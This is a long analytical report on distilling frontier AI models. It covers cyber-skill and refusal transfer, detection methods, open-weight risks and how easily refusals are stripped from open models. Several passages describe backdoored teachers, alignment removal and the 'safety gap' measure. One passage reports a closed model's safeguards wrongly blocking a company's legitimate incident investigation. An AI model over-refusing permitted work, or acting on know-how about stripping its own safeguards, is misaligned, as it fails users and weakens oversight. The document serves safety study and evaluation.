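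After reinforcement learning, the advantage depended on the inference budget, as OKDIARIO reported, although Asianet Newsable writes more loosely that it persisted "at higher inference budgets". At about 16,000 tokens, the advantage clearly reversed on ExploitBench, where the student that had seen only summaries led by 4.4 points.

Exact traces may have taught the student to reason at length, so that it ran out of tokens when the budget was small. This is a guess, but it fits the results. For security, the result at the largest budget matters more than the reversal, because a serious attacker can pay for more tokens.

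A bigger problem for OpenAI's defence is that the student trained only on summaries still reached 73% of the other student's score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. Hiding the traces seems to have made the student less capable but still useful.

Reinforcement learning also had a larger effect than the traces. It raised the score of the student with summaries from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro, while exact traces had added 11.8 points after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning doesn't require a teacher if software can check the answers. Much of the student's final ability may therefore have come from this training rather than from the teacher, though what the student learned from the teacher may have made the training more effective.

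The study does not show how much the teacher contributed, because it compares two kinds of distillation. A third copy given only the reinforcement learning would have helped. 日本時事新聞 also gives no score for the teacher or for the student before training, so readers cannot calculate what share of the gap between them was closed. The study used a single student, and OpenAI says it will test other students and training methods. OpenAI nevertheless concludes that protecting reasoning traces can limit the transfer of cyber skills. That seems reasonable for an attacker with a large budget, but these numbers do not support a stronger claim.

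### Whether refusals survive

Anthropic's prediction that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards covers two different kinds of protection. External safeguards run outside the model, so a student cannot acquire them by training on the teacher's replies.

A student model can learn to refuse from its teacher, because refusals are text like any other reply. If the training data contains harmful requests that the teacher declined, fine-tuning makes the student more likely to decline such requests too. But a laboratory collecting programming examples has little reason to keep refusals, which contain no code. Whether the student becomes more cautious may then depend on what it learns from the remaining examples.

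*Imprinting* (2026) tests this with two families of teachers, based on the open models Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Each family included an ordinary teacher, one unusually inclined to avoid harm and one unusually willing to accept it. All of them taught the same three students a task unrelated to their attitudes to harm, close to the academic questions in the MMLU-Pro test. The students improved at the task and also moved towards their teacher's attitude to harm.

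The Qwen teachers had a consistent effect. The harm-avoiding teacher made all three students avoid harm more than they had before distillation, and more than the ordinary teacher's students did. The harm-accepting teacher had the opposite effect. Transfer from the Mistral teachers was weaker and depended more on the student.

These results are evidence against a general rule that distillation removes safety, since a student taught by a cautious model can end up more cautious than it was at the start. No student could belong to both the Qwen and the Mistral family, so at least three of the six pairings crossed model families, and the effect may not require a shared base model. It is unclear how strong the effect would be with Claude as the teacher. A tendency to avoid harm is also less specific than a reliable refusal to help with a particular kind of attack.

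More specific refusals seem to transfer less well. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* also used teachers with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made them refuse almost every time it appeared. Students inherited little of this behaviour when trained on the teachers' text, but could inherit substantially more when trained on the teachers' logits. An outsider normally has only the text, so the text result is the relevant one.

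A backdoor is an artificial test case, though, while normal refusal training covers many kinds of request. The paper's explanation is that broad properties can pass through text, while rare behaviour tied to a condition depends more on the training method and on how often the student sees the trigger. Normal refusals probably fall in between. They are part of a general tendency, but they appear only when someone asks for something harmful, and a data set of programming tasks may contain few such requests.

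Tests of finished models have similarly mixed results. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models that learned to reason by distillation with ordinary instruction-following models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced toxic text 20.3% of the time, against 17.7% for the ordinary ones. They also gave stereotyped answers more than twice as often, at 10.5% against 4.9%.

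The distilled models did better on privacy. Under one form of attack, they leaked private information in 49.7% of cases, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary models, and they refused more often. But they also too often answered questions about events after their training data ended. A developer who tested only privacy would conclude that distillation had made the models safer, even though they did worse on stereotypes.

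*Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why results might differ between teachers. Its mathematical model, borrowed from statistical physics, treats answering and refusing as two states that the student can settle into, with the teacher pulling it towards one or the other. If the teacher distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones well, the student can become both more useful and safer; otherwise it has to trade one for the other. This would make a carefully trained model such as Claude a comparatively good teacher for a laboratory that wanted its student to learn refusals. The paper is theoretical and does not measure any commercial model.

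A student may also learn from another student, and safety behaviour could disappear at any of these added steps. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows a trait other than refusal through ten generations of distillation. Most of the loss came at the first step, and the trait faded slowly after that. Measurements inside the models suggested that about half of the teacher's internal signal would remain at the thirtieth generation and 45% at the hundredth.

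Those last two numbers are extrapolations, and the study covered few teachers. If refusals behave in the same way, the first laboratory to distil a model matters far more for safety than any later one. A model could also carry the trait without showing it, so behavioural tests alone might miss it.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a student's own refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that open models became more harmful after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions and answers. An OpenAI model wrote the answers in Alpaca and people wrote those in Dolly, so the loss of safety does not seem to depend on having an AI teacher. GPT-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model, became less harmful after the same training, and the paper suggests that OpenAI had built safeguards into its fine-tuning service.

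Lu saw related damage while training an internal company assistant, when new knowledge degraded behaviour the model had learned earlier. On-policy distillation recovered that behaviour. After distillation, a laboratory could repair a student's refusals in a similar way, or train the student to refuse from scratch. If the published model then declined harmful requests, that would be little evidence of whether the teacher's refusals had transferred.

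Few developers would notice the loss with their usual tests. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of distillation check whether the student kept the teacher's abilities, but not whether it kept the teacher's safety training. The Frontier Model Forum's more cautious claim, that safeguards may not carry over, fits this evidence better than Anthropic's prediction does.

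Anthropic could test its prediction without help from the laboratories it accuses. It could train one copy of an open model on its records of the exchanges and another on a similar amount of human-written text, then count how often each refuses harmful requests. If both refused less often than the original model, fine-tuning itself would be the likely cause. If the copy trained on Claude's replies refused more often than the other copy, at least some of Claude's caution would have transferred.

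## How to tell whether one model was trained on another

Outsiders who want to know whether a model was trained on Claude's outputs usually have only the finished model, which they can query over the internet or, if the weights are open, download and examine.

"This model was distilled from Claude" can mean three things. The weakest claim, presence, is that the training data included some text written by Claude. A stronger claim, source, is that the text came from a specific model, for example Claude Opus 4.6 and not an older Claude or another company's model. The strongest claim, effect, is that this text made the student model more capable than it would otherwise have been. The fear about withheld models concerns effect, but most detection methods can establish only presence.

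### Asking the model its name

The simplest test is to ask a model who made it. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves. *Just Ask* (2026) reports a similar share, 11 of 41, and OpenAI was the developer they most often claimed.

A quarter of models claim to be a different model, so such a claim can't be strong evidence that one was trained on the other. Google's Gemini-Pro, for example, claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when people asked in Chinese. Google is unlikely to have needed Baidu's model as a teacher. More likely, its training data included Chinese web pages containing responses in which Wenxin gave its name.

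Some models give another model's name as their own. Li and colleagues attribute this to hallucination, because these models' writing differed from that of the models they named. The difference is good evidence that these models were not rebranded copies. It does not rule out distillation, since a student model can learn from some of a teacher's replies and still write differently.

A model's correct answer about its identity is also weak evidence. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used automatically generated trick questions to make models contradict their own identity. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B claimed to be another model in 21% of attempts, while the version trained to follow instructions never did. Lee and colleagues conclude that base models are more distilled. A simpler explanation is that the later training taught the model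 its name, which any developer can do easily. The measured rate also depends on which questions are counted. DeepSeek-V3 misnamed itself in 25% of attempts, but in only 7% under a stricter count that excluded questions already containing identity-related words.

### Comparing wording and reasoning

Lee and colleagues also had a language model rate how closely other models' answers resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 4.17, almost as high as an earlier release of GPT-4o itself (4.24), while Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.63. Qwen-Max's score is suspicious, but nobody knows what an equally good model would score if it had never been trained on GPT-4o's answers.

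Similarity can also point to the wrong teacher. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained students on known teachers, then tried to pick the right teacher from four candidates, where guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Counting shared word sequences identified Llama 3.3 every time, Qwen3-8B a third of the time and gpt-oss-120b never. The comparison of Kimi K3's outputs with American models' hidden reasoning has the same weakness because it also relies on similarity.

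Model fingerprinting usually tests whether one model is a modified copy of another's weights, rather than whether it was trained on another's outputs. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tests this on about 700 suspect models. The Chinese laboratories are accused of collecting Claude's replies, not of stealing its weights, so a fingerprint test that found no match would not clear them.

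Fingerprinting researchers take false accusations seriously. *Stemma* (2026) uses 770 pairs of models, 672 of them unrelated, and measures how many related pairs a method finds when it wrongly links only 1% of the unrelated pairs, or about seven. *SELF* (2025) warns that, with some methods, a malicious accuser can choose inputs that make unrelated models look alike, so an accuser should publish the test before running it.

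### Testing for training data

A language model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on than to similar text it has not seen. Tests based on this, called membership inference, work poorly on single passages. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained 50 copies of a small Llama model on a Qwen model's reasoning and another 50 on reference answers to the same questions. On a single passage of Qwen's reasoning, a copy trained on Qwen's reasoning outscored a copy trained on the reference answers just 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

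Adding up the evidence from 500 passages separated the two groups perfectly. The result is a p-value, an estimate of how often an innocent model would look at least as guilty as the suspect:

p = (1 + k) / (M + 1)

where M is the number of innocent copies and k is how many of them score at least as high as the suspect. With 50 innocent copies, p cannot fall below 1/51, or about 2%. A lower value requires more copies, which would be very expensive at the size of a frontier model. Chen and Du also assume that the tester knows some of the suspect's training questions and can imitate its training procedure. And none of their innocent copies had learned from a different model's reasoning, so the perfect result does not show that the test can distinguish one teacher from another.

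Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. They give both versions a text y by each candidate teacher and compute

score = L_R(y) − L_S(y)

where L is the average loss per token, R is the earlier version and S is the suspect. A positive score means that the newer model finds the text less surprising than the older one did. The candidate with the highest average score is the most likely teacher. This identified the right teacher for all 19 students in their main experiment. It also picked DeepSeek's R1 from ten candidates for seven public models that are known to have learned from it.

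Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher is harder than choosing the best match. Rawat and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list and checked whether their test wrongly identified another model as the teacher. It never did when they set the threshold using other students of the same teacher, but it did in 5 of 19 cases when they set it using only other teachers. The test also missed six of the seven students of Llama 3.3, which does not write long reasoning traces.

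Hidden reasoning is the biggest problem for cases involving Claude. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces, they no longer identified R1 as the teacher of any of the seven models. Outsiders who test for Claude have much the same problem because they can't see its full traces. Anthropic can see them and could run the test itself, but it would need an earlier version of the suspect model that had not learned from Claude. Anthropic says that Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all learned from Claude, so comparing one of them with the next might show very little.

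### Watermarks that survive training

A developer can prepare for such tests by watermarking its model's text. When several next words would work equally well, the model chooses between them using a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice the watermark, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it more often than expected by chance.

A student model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the watermark's word preferences. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a test in which the tester feeds watermarked text to the suspect model and checks whether the next words it predicts are ones the watermark key favours. The tester has to leave out repeated phrases, because the model might copy them from the text it was given.

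These tests can be very sensitive. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) reports p-values below 1 in 100,000 when only 1% of the student's fine-tuning data was watermarked. Results depend heavily on the setting and the p-value threshold. In one setting, *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports detecting 45% of distilled models at a p-value of 0.001 or less, where an older method detected 1.3%. At 0.05 or less, the new method detected 96% to 100% for every teacher, but that threshold would also flag about one in twenty models that weren't trained on the teacher's output.

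*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes student models that acquired a mark from a teacher model even though it only scored their answers, as DeepSeek allegedly had Claude do. The mark was still detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it.

None of this helps much with the existing accusations. In August, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced a watermark for future Claude models, with older models to follow over the next months. The campaigns for which Anthropic has given dates ran no later than July, so the replies they collected do not contain it. The watermark is also sparse in code, where few words are interchangeable, and code was one of the laboratories' main targets. It does not identify the customer, and if Anthropic uses one key for every version of Claude, it will not identify the version.

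### Server logs and release dates

The teacher's developer can compare its logs with the student's development. For example, Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

The logs record which version of Claude answered each request. They can also rule out some claims of distillation, because a model cannot have been trained on a reply sent after its training ended. A match in dates is weaker evidence, because a laboratory preparing a launch might also use Claude heavily to write code or compare products. Anthropic has not published an error rate for this kind of attribution.

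Logs would be more convincing if combined with a test of the student's weights. Anthropic could compare the probabilities the student assigns to the replies Anthropic sent to suspected accounts with those it assigns to Claude's replies to similar questions that were never sent to anyone. If the probabilities were consistently higher for the sent replies, a general resemblance to Claude could not explain the difference, because Claude wrote both sets. Neither of Anthropic's reports on distillation describes such a test.

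### Innocent explanations

A test can be right that a student learned from a teacher's text and still mislead people about how the text got there.

People post chatbots' answers online, and developers collect web pages for training. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes web collections that mix human-written and machine-written text without labels. When the Spark model from the Chinese company iFlytek appeared to name OpenAI as its developer, iFlytek blamed widely used data sets that contained links to OpenAI.

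The text may also have come in a data set that somebody else made. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, traced the documented origins of four model releases and found 1,060 dependencies on other models and data sets, in chains of up to eight steps. For example, part of the training data for a model called DR Tulu goes back to Claude Sonnet 3.7 through an intermediate source. The developers had not known about some of these dependencies. A laboratory that buys data from a vendor may know even less about its origins, and two laboratories with the same vendor could end up with similar models without either having queried the teacher.

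The student may also have learned from an intermediate model that had itself learned from the suspected teacher, and a test like this can mistake a related model for the teacher. When Rawat and colleagues applied their test to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the best matches were DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. They had no suitable earlier version of gpt-oss-120b to compare it with and regard the result as highly uncertain. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's o1, which ranked low in the test because OpenAI hides its reasoning, influenced all three models.

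The last explanation other than distillation is that the provider of a hosted model may be forwarding requests to the teacher. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing this almost 300,000 times in ten days. A researcher whose questions Moonshot forwarded would have received Claude's wording, perhaps Claude's name and, if Claude's output was watermarked, the watermark too. Every test would have pointed to distillation, even if nobody had trained Kimi on Claude's text. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded only some requests, so two researchers asking the same question could have reached different models.

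The comparison text might also come from the wrong model, for example when a researcher buys "Claude" from a reseller to compare it with a suspect. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, checked 24 model services sold by three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint test of whether they were running the advertised model. They caution that such tests support a conclusion about which model answered but do not prove it.

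Downloaded weights avoid the forwarding problem because a tester can run them on a computer with no network connection, where all the output comes from those weights. The other explanations remain possible because they concern what the model learned during training.

Anyone with the weights can also check whether a hosted service is running the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that uses 200 requests to measure how typical the replies are of that model. When another model wrote a tenth of the replies, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognise test questions and answer those with the right model, so testing the weights directly is safer when they are available.

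### How far self-naming should move a belief

Suppose a model claims to be Claude, and there are only two possible explanations. Either its developer distilled Claude (D), or Claude's text reached the training data through the web (W). Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing the evidence E:

P(D | E) / P(W | E) = P(D) / P(W) × P(E | D) / P(E | W)

All the numbers here are invented. Before the test, the probability of distillation is 30%, so the odds are 3 to 7. A distilled model claims to be Claude 35% of the time, and a model with only web contamination does so 25% of the time. A claim to be Claude therefore multiplies the odds by 0.35 / 0.25, or 1.4, which raises the probability of distillation to 37.5%. If the model had given its correct name, the probability would have fallen to 27%. Asking a hundred more times would add little, because the answers all come from the same training.

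A much better test might detect 90% of distilled models and flag only 5% of models that have never seen Claude's text. If those were the only two possibilities, a positive result would multiply the odds of distillation by 18 and raise the probability to 89%. If the alternative to distillation is instead that the model picked up Claude's text from the web, and the test flags 60% of such models, a positive result multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability to 39%.

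This problem also affects the published error rates. Chen and Du's innocent models had no access to the teacher's text, and the basic watermark tests likewise detect whether a model trained on any marked text at all. The false-positive rates of these tests therefore do not measure how often they would flag a laboratory that merely collected the same web pages as everyone else.

### Which conclusions each method supports

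| Method | What the tester needs | Presence | Source | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-naming | Access to the suspect | Weak hint | No | No |
| Similarity | Text from both models | Hint | Unreliable | No |
| Membership tests | The suspect's probabilities, the teacher's text, and an earlier version or comparison models | Yes, if well calibrated | Only if the true teacher is among the candidates | No |
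| Watermarks | The secret key and access to the suspect | Yes | The developer; the version only if it has its own key | No |
| Server logs and dates | The teacher's records | No | Which version's replies reached the laboratory | No |
| Logs combined with a membership test | The teacher's records and the suspect's weights | Yes | Yes, if the replies were not also available elsewhere | No |

None of these methods measures how much a model gained from training on another model's outputs, because the training can leave a detectable trace without making the model much better. Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher of a small Qwen model after 32 training examples. They also trained a small Llama model on gpt-oss-120b's outputs and could identify the teacher, although the training had brought no major improvement. Measuring the gain requires a controlled comparison with a model trained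 without the teacher's text.

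## What changes when the weights are published

Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, CBS News reports. It banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because Claude runs on systems Anthropic oversees. If the same people had run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer would probably never have known.

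### What the developer gives up

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, its external safeguards no longer cover the copies that people run themselves. The developer also cannot withdraw the model, or repair a safeguard in those copies after someone finds a weakness. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes these losses as permanent, because anyone can copy the files and pass them on.

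The developer keeps its legal rights after publishing the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro under its own licence, which requires companies that sell the model as a service and bill more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Such terms can influence a large hosting company but do little to stop an anonymous attacker.

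A developer therefore has to take most of its precautions before publication. When Z.ai (Zhipu) announced GLM-5.3 in August, it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It used the time to test the model further and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

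Two weeks may help those partners fix existing flaws, but new ones keep appearing. In October, the research organisation Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

### What stays with the model

Three obstacles remain after publication: the model's refusal training, the cost of hardware and any gaps in the model's knowledge. Refusal training is the weakest, because anyone with the weights can modify them.

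Hardware is an obstacle for individuals. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Even a version compressed to half a byte per parameter needs 1.4 terabytes, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold, as ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* points out.

Renting access to a model is much cheaper than buying the hardware to run it. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens at the developers' advertised prices, would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hosting company can monitor its customers too, but a customer it bans can go to another host or rent computers and run the model privately.

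Gaps in a model's knowledge are harder to undo than refusals, because removing refusals does not teach the model anything. Moonshot tried to create such a gap in Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning environments, while keeping general programming skills. The finished model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, The Indian Express reports. Nobody outside the company had verified the results.

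The filtering doubled the share of problems that the model failed to solve, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still solved 81% and did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3. One reason may be that general programming skill is useful for attacks, as OpenAI argues about distillation. Another may be that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, according to ITHome, so filtering the new data would not have removed abilities K3 already had.

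Moonshot said its aim was "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a modest goal, since stronger closed models already existed. In Moonshot's published results, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 on ExploitBench and K3.1 Pro scored 74.7. The limit also rises as closed models improve, which permits more dangerous open models over time.

Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, and they appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that day. Outsiders can now test K3.1 Pro themselves, but they would also need Moonshot's internal test and the unfiltered version to repeat the comparison.

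### Models that refuse very little

Some open models refuse so rarely that there is little need to remove their refusals. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

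This is good evidence that the two models differ in refusals, but it is less useful for comparing their cyber skills, since one of them never completed the test.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agrees that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. But the safeguards apparently do block some sensitive biology questions, since CAISI found that they block fewer than those of the American models it used for comparison. GLM-5.2 also seemed harder to talk out of its refusals than other Chinese open models. SaferAI's result therefore does not mean that GLM-5.2 never refuses.

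GLM-5.2 is not the only such model. UK AISI reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of recent open models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 also helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without objecting.

For cyberattacks, the last step, removing refusals, may be unnecessary with these models. An attacker could download GLM-5.2 and use it as it is. If someone uses an altered GLM model to write an exploit in a future incident, the original might have written it too. For biology, removing refusals probably still makes some difference.

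### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimates that the best open model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since that date.

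The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. This threshold favors open models, and the average lag would be six months if Epoch instead required the open model's main estimate to be higher.

UK AISI measured cyber skills separately in July. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated corporate network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The institute therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

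DeepSeek V4-Pro fits that range less well. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was therefore probably more than seven months behind on long attacks. The network had no active defenders, so the results do not show how either model would do against a well-protected company.

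Other estimates of the lag mostly fall between three and seven months. Lyptus Research put it at about 5.7 months on offensive cyber tasks, as The Decoder reported. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills. Epoch and the British institute use different tests, so Epoch's figure does not show that the gap had widened since July.

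The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). It puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind as of 3 December 2026.

The lag behind withheld models may well be longer. Epoch AI can include only models with enough public benchmark results, and it notes that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. It adds that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for public ones. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched in the British tests were commercially available. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that the institute had ever seen, and its July results do not show whether open models will make similar jumps.

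### Why a short lag is not evidence of distillation

A lag of only a few months could come from copying, but it would also be expected if several capable laboratories read the same research and used similar methods. Axios reports, for example, that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. This kind of training does not need a teacher model.

The history of the lag is not clear evidence of distillation either. Epoch AI had previously found that the lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The US agencies date the distillation campaigns to at least late 2024, after much of that period had passed. In early 2026, with large campaigns under way, the lag was slightly longer. Distillation may still have helped, since the Chinese laboratories might otherwise have fallen further behind, but the lag alone is not enough to establish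 whether it did.

The Zhipu campaign that Anthropic described took place in June and July, too late to have contributed much to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. Z.ai may have collected Claude's replies earlier without Anthropic noticing, but the model's short lag is not evidence that it did.

People have also used a wide gap as evidence of distillation. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 trailed American models so far on cyber exploits. An uneven set of skills could be evidence of distillation if a student lacked exactly what its teacher's safeguards had blocked. But if a narrow gap and a wide one both count in favour of distillation, the size of the gap can't help show whether distillation happened.

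### Which suspected students are open

Many of the suspected student models have open weights. The US agencies named DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and anyone can download all three.

Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest distillation campaign, keeps some of its Qwen models closed. Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus, from one of the generations that Anthropic says learned from Claude, as available only through Alibaba's hosted service. The earlier Qwen3-Max was also available only that way. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November and is also closed.

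Alibaba has not published the weights of these versions. Even if Qwen 3.6 Plus learned a dangerous skill from Claude, Alibaba can still monitor its use, ban customers and withdraw it. Alibaba has published the weights of other Qwen models, including a large one in July 2025, so an accusation against "Qwen" has to specify the version. Alibaba could also use a closed Qwen model to train an open one, but anyone alleging this would have to prove a second distillation.

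Keeping Qwen 3.6 Plus closed probably withheld little general ability from the public. The model scored 149.1 on Epoch's index, and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released about three weeks later, scored 151.6.

### The case for open weights

Organisations that run a model themselves do not have to send their data to its developer, and they can adapt the model to their own work. The developer also cannot change or discontinue a model they depend on. Some safety research requires access to the weights, including work at UK AISI. Mozilla gives examples that have little to do with frontier models, such as a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

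The industry letter of July acknowledged that open models carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness helps people find and fix flaws. Moonshot similarly argues that open models help organisations secure older software that receives little attention.

Hugging Face's experience supports this argument. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, the company tried to investigate with advanced closed models. CBS News reports that safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its reverse engineering as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open models to help with the investigation.

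Closed developers can reduce this problem by approving trusted defenders in advance. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer cyber and biology safeguards, to organisations that pass its verification programmes. But open models still have an advantage here, because a company under attack may not have time to apply and would depend on Anthropic's decision.

The advantage is smaller where defenders are slow. In the Firefox example, the fixes already existed, but an attacker with GLM-5.3 could have exploited the flaws before users received the fixes. The argument is weaker still for biology, because vaccines take far longer to develop and distribute than software updates.

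Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days later that he disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". Easier access for researchers does not settle the disagreement, because attackers can study the same weights.

The companies also claimed that open models increase transparency. Open weights do make a model's behavior easier to examine, because outsiders can run and test the model without the developer's permission. They reveal much less about its origins. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Someone who downloads a model suspected of being distilled therefore doesn't get the records that could show which model it was distilled from.

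## What is known about removing alignment from open weights

People who download an open-weight model can change it, and its refusals are among the easiest things to change. The UK AI Security Institute writes that safeguards come off open-weight models "quickly and cheaply". Published tests support this well for small and medium-sized models, but are less informative about how dangerous the altered models are, which depends on whether they correctly answer the questions they used to refuse.

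### Why refusals come off so easily

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, by learning to predict enormous amounts of text. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data, and it leaves what the model has learned about toxins or software flaws in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who called this kind of change a "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the model.

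Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, looked for the wrapper inside four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The most detailed results are for OLMo-3, whose developer publishes versions from many points in training. The model's internal representation of right and wrong formed during pretraining, and later training reoriented it once without rebuilding it. The signal behind refusals was mostly new, with a similarity of 0.155 to its closest precursor in the pretrained model (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation).

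Refusals depended on only a small part of OLMo-3, so removing them left most of the model unchanged. Its refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while its score for judging moral scenarios hardly changed (0.73 and 0.75). The starting refusal rate was low, though, so there were few refusals to remove.

It is unclear how general this is. In OLMo-3, refusals responded to signs that a request was harmful and drew little on the model's wider moral representations. In Llama, refusals seemed to draw on more of those representations. The work is a preprint by a single author.

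### What a claim of removal has to measure

Someone who claims to have removed a model's refusals should report how often it refused before and after, whether its new answers are correct, and how much general ability it has kept.

The figure from before the alteration matters because some models already refuse very little. The unaltered Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber tasks, so the same behavior in an altered copy is not evidence that the alteration removed its alignment.

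Refusal rates also depend on how the tester asks. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism put harmful requests to 27 models. The models answered 17% of requests when the stated purpose was to cause harm and 42% when it was research. In 15% of all responses, the model warned about the danger and then supplied the content. A tester who only checks whether a reply opens with a refusal would count these responses as safe.

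Correct answers are harder to measure. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine willingness and knowledge in one number:

D = c × a

Here c is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers, a is its accuracy on questions about related knowledge, and D is its "effective dangerous capability". The "safety gap" is D after alignment removal minus D before it.

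A hypothetical model that answers 5% of dangerous requests and gets 60% of the knowledge questions right has a D of 0.03. Removing its refusals so that it answers 98% of those requests with the same accuracy raises D to 0.59. If the removal also damages the model and its accuracy drops to 28%, D rises only to 0.27.

Even the damaged model's D of 0.27 is too high, because the knowledge questions have four options each and a model that knew nothing would get a quarter of them right by guessing. If that model were equally willing to answer, its D would be almost 0.25. The damaged model refuses almost nothing, but it has hardly any dangerous knowledge left. Subtracting the score for guessing would make the measure more useful.

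D also combines results from different questions. The requests are open-ended and the knowledge questions are multiple-choice, so a model might do well on the knowledge questions and still give poor instructions. Dombrowski and colleagues chose this proxy because they knew of no set of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could be a security risk.

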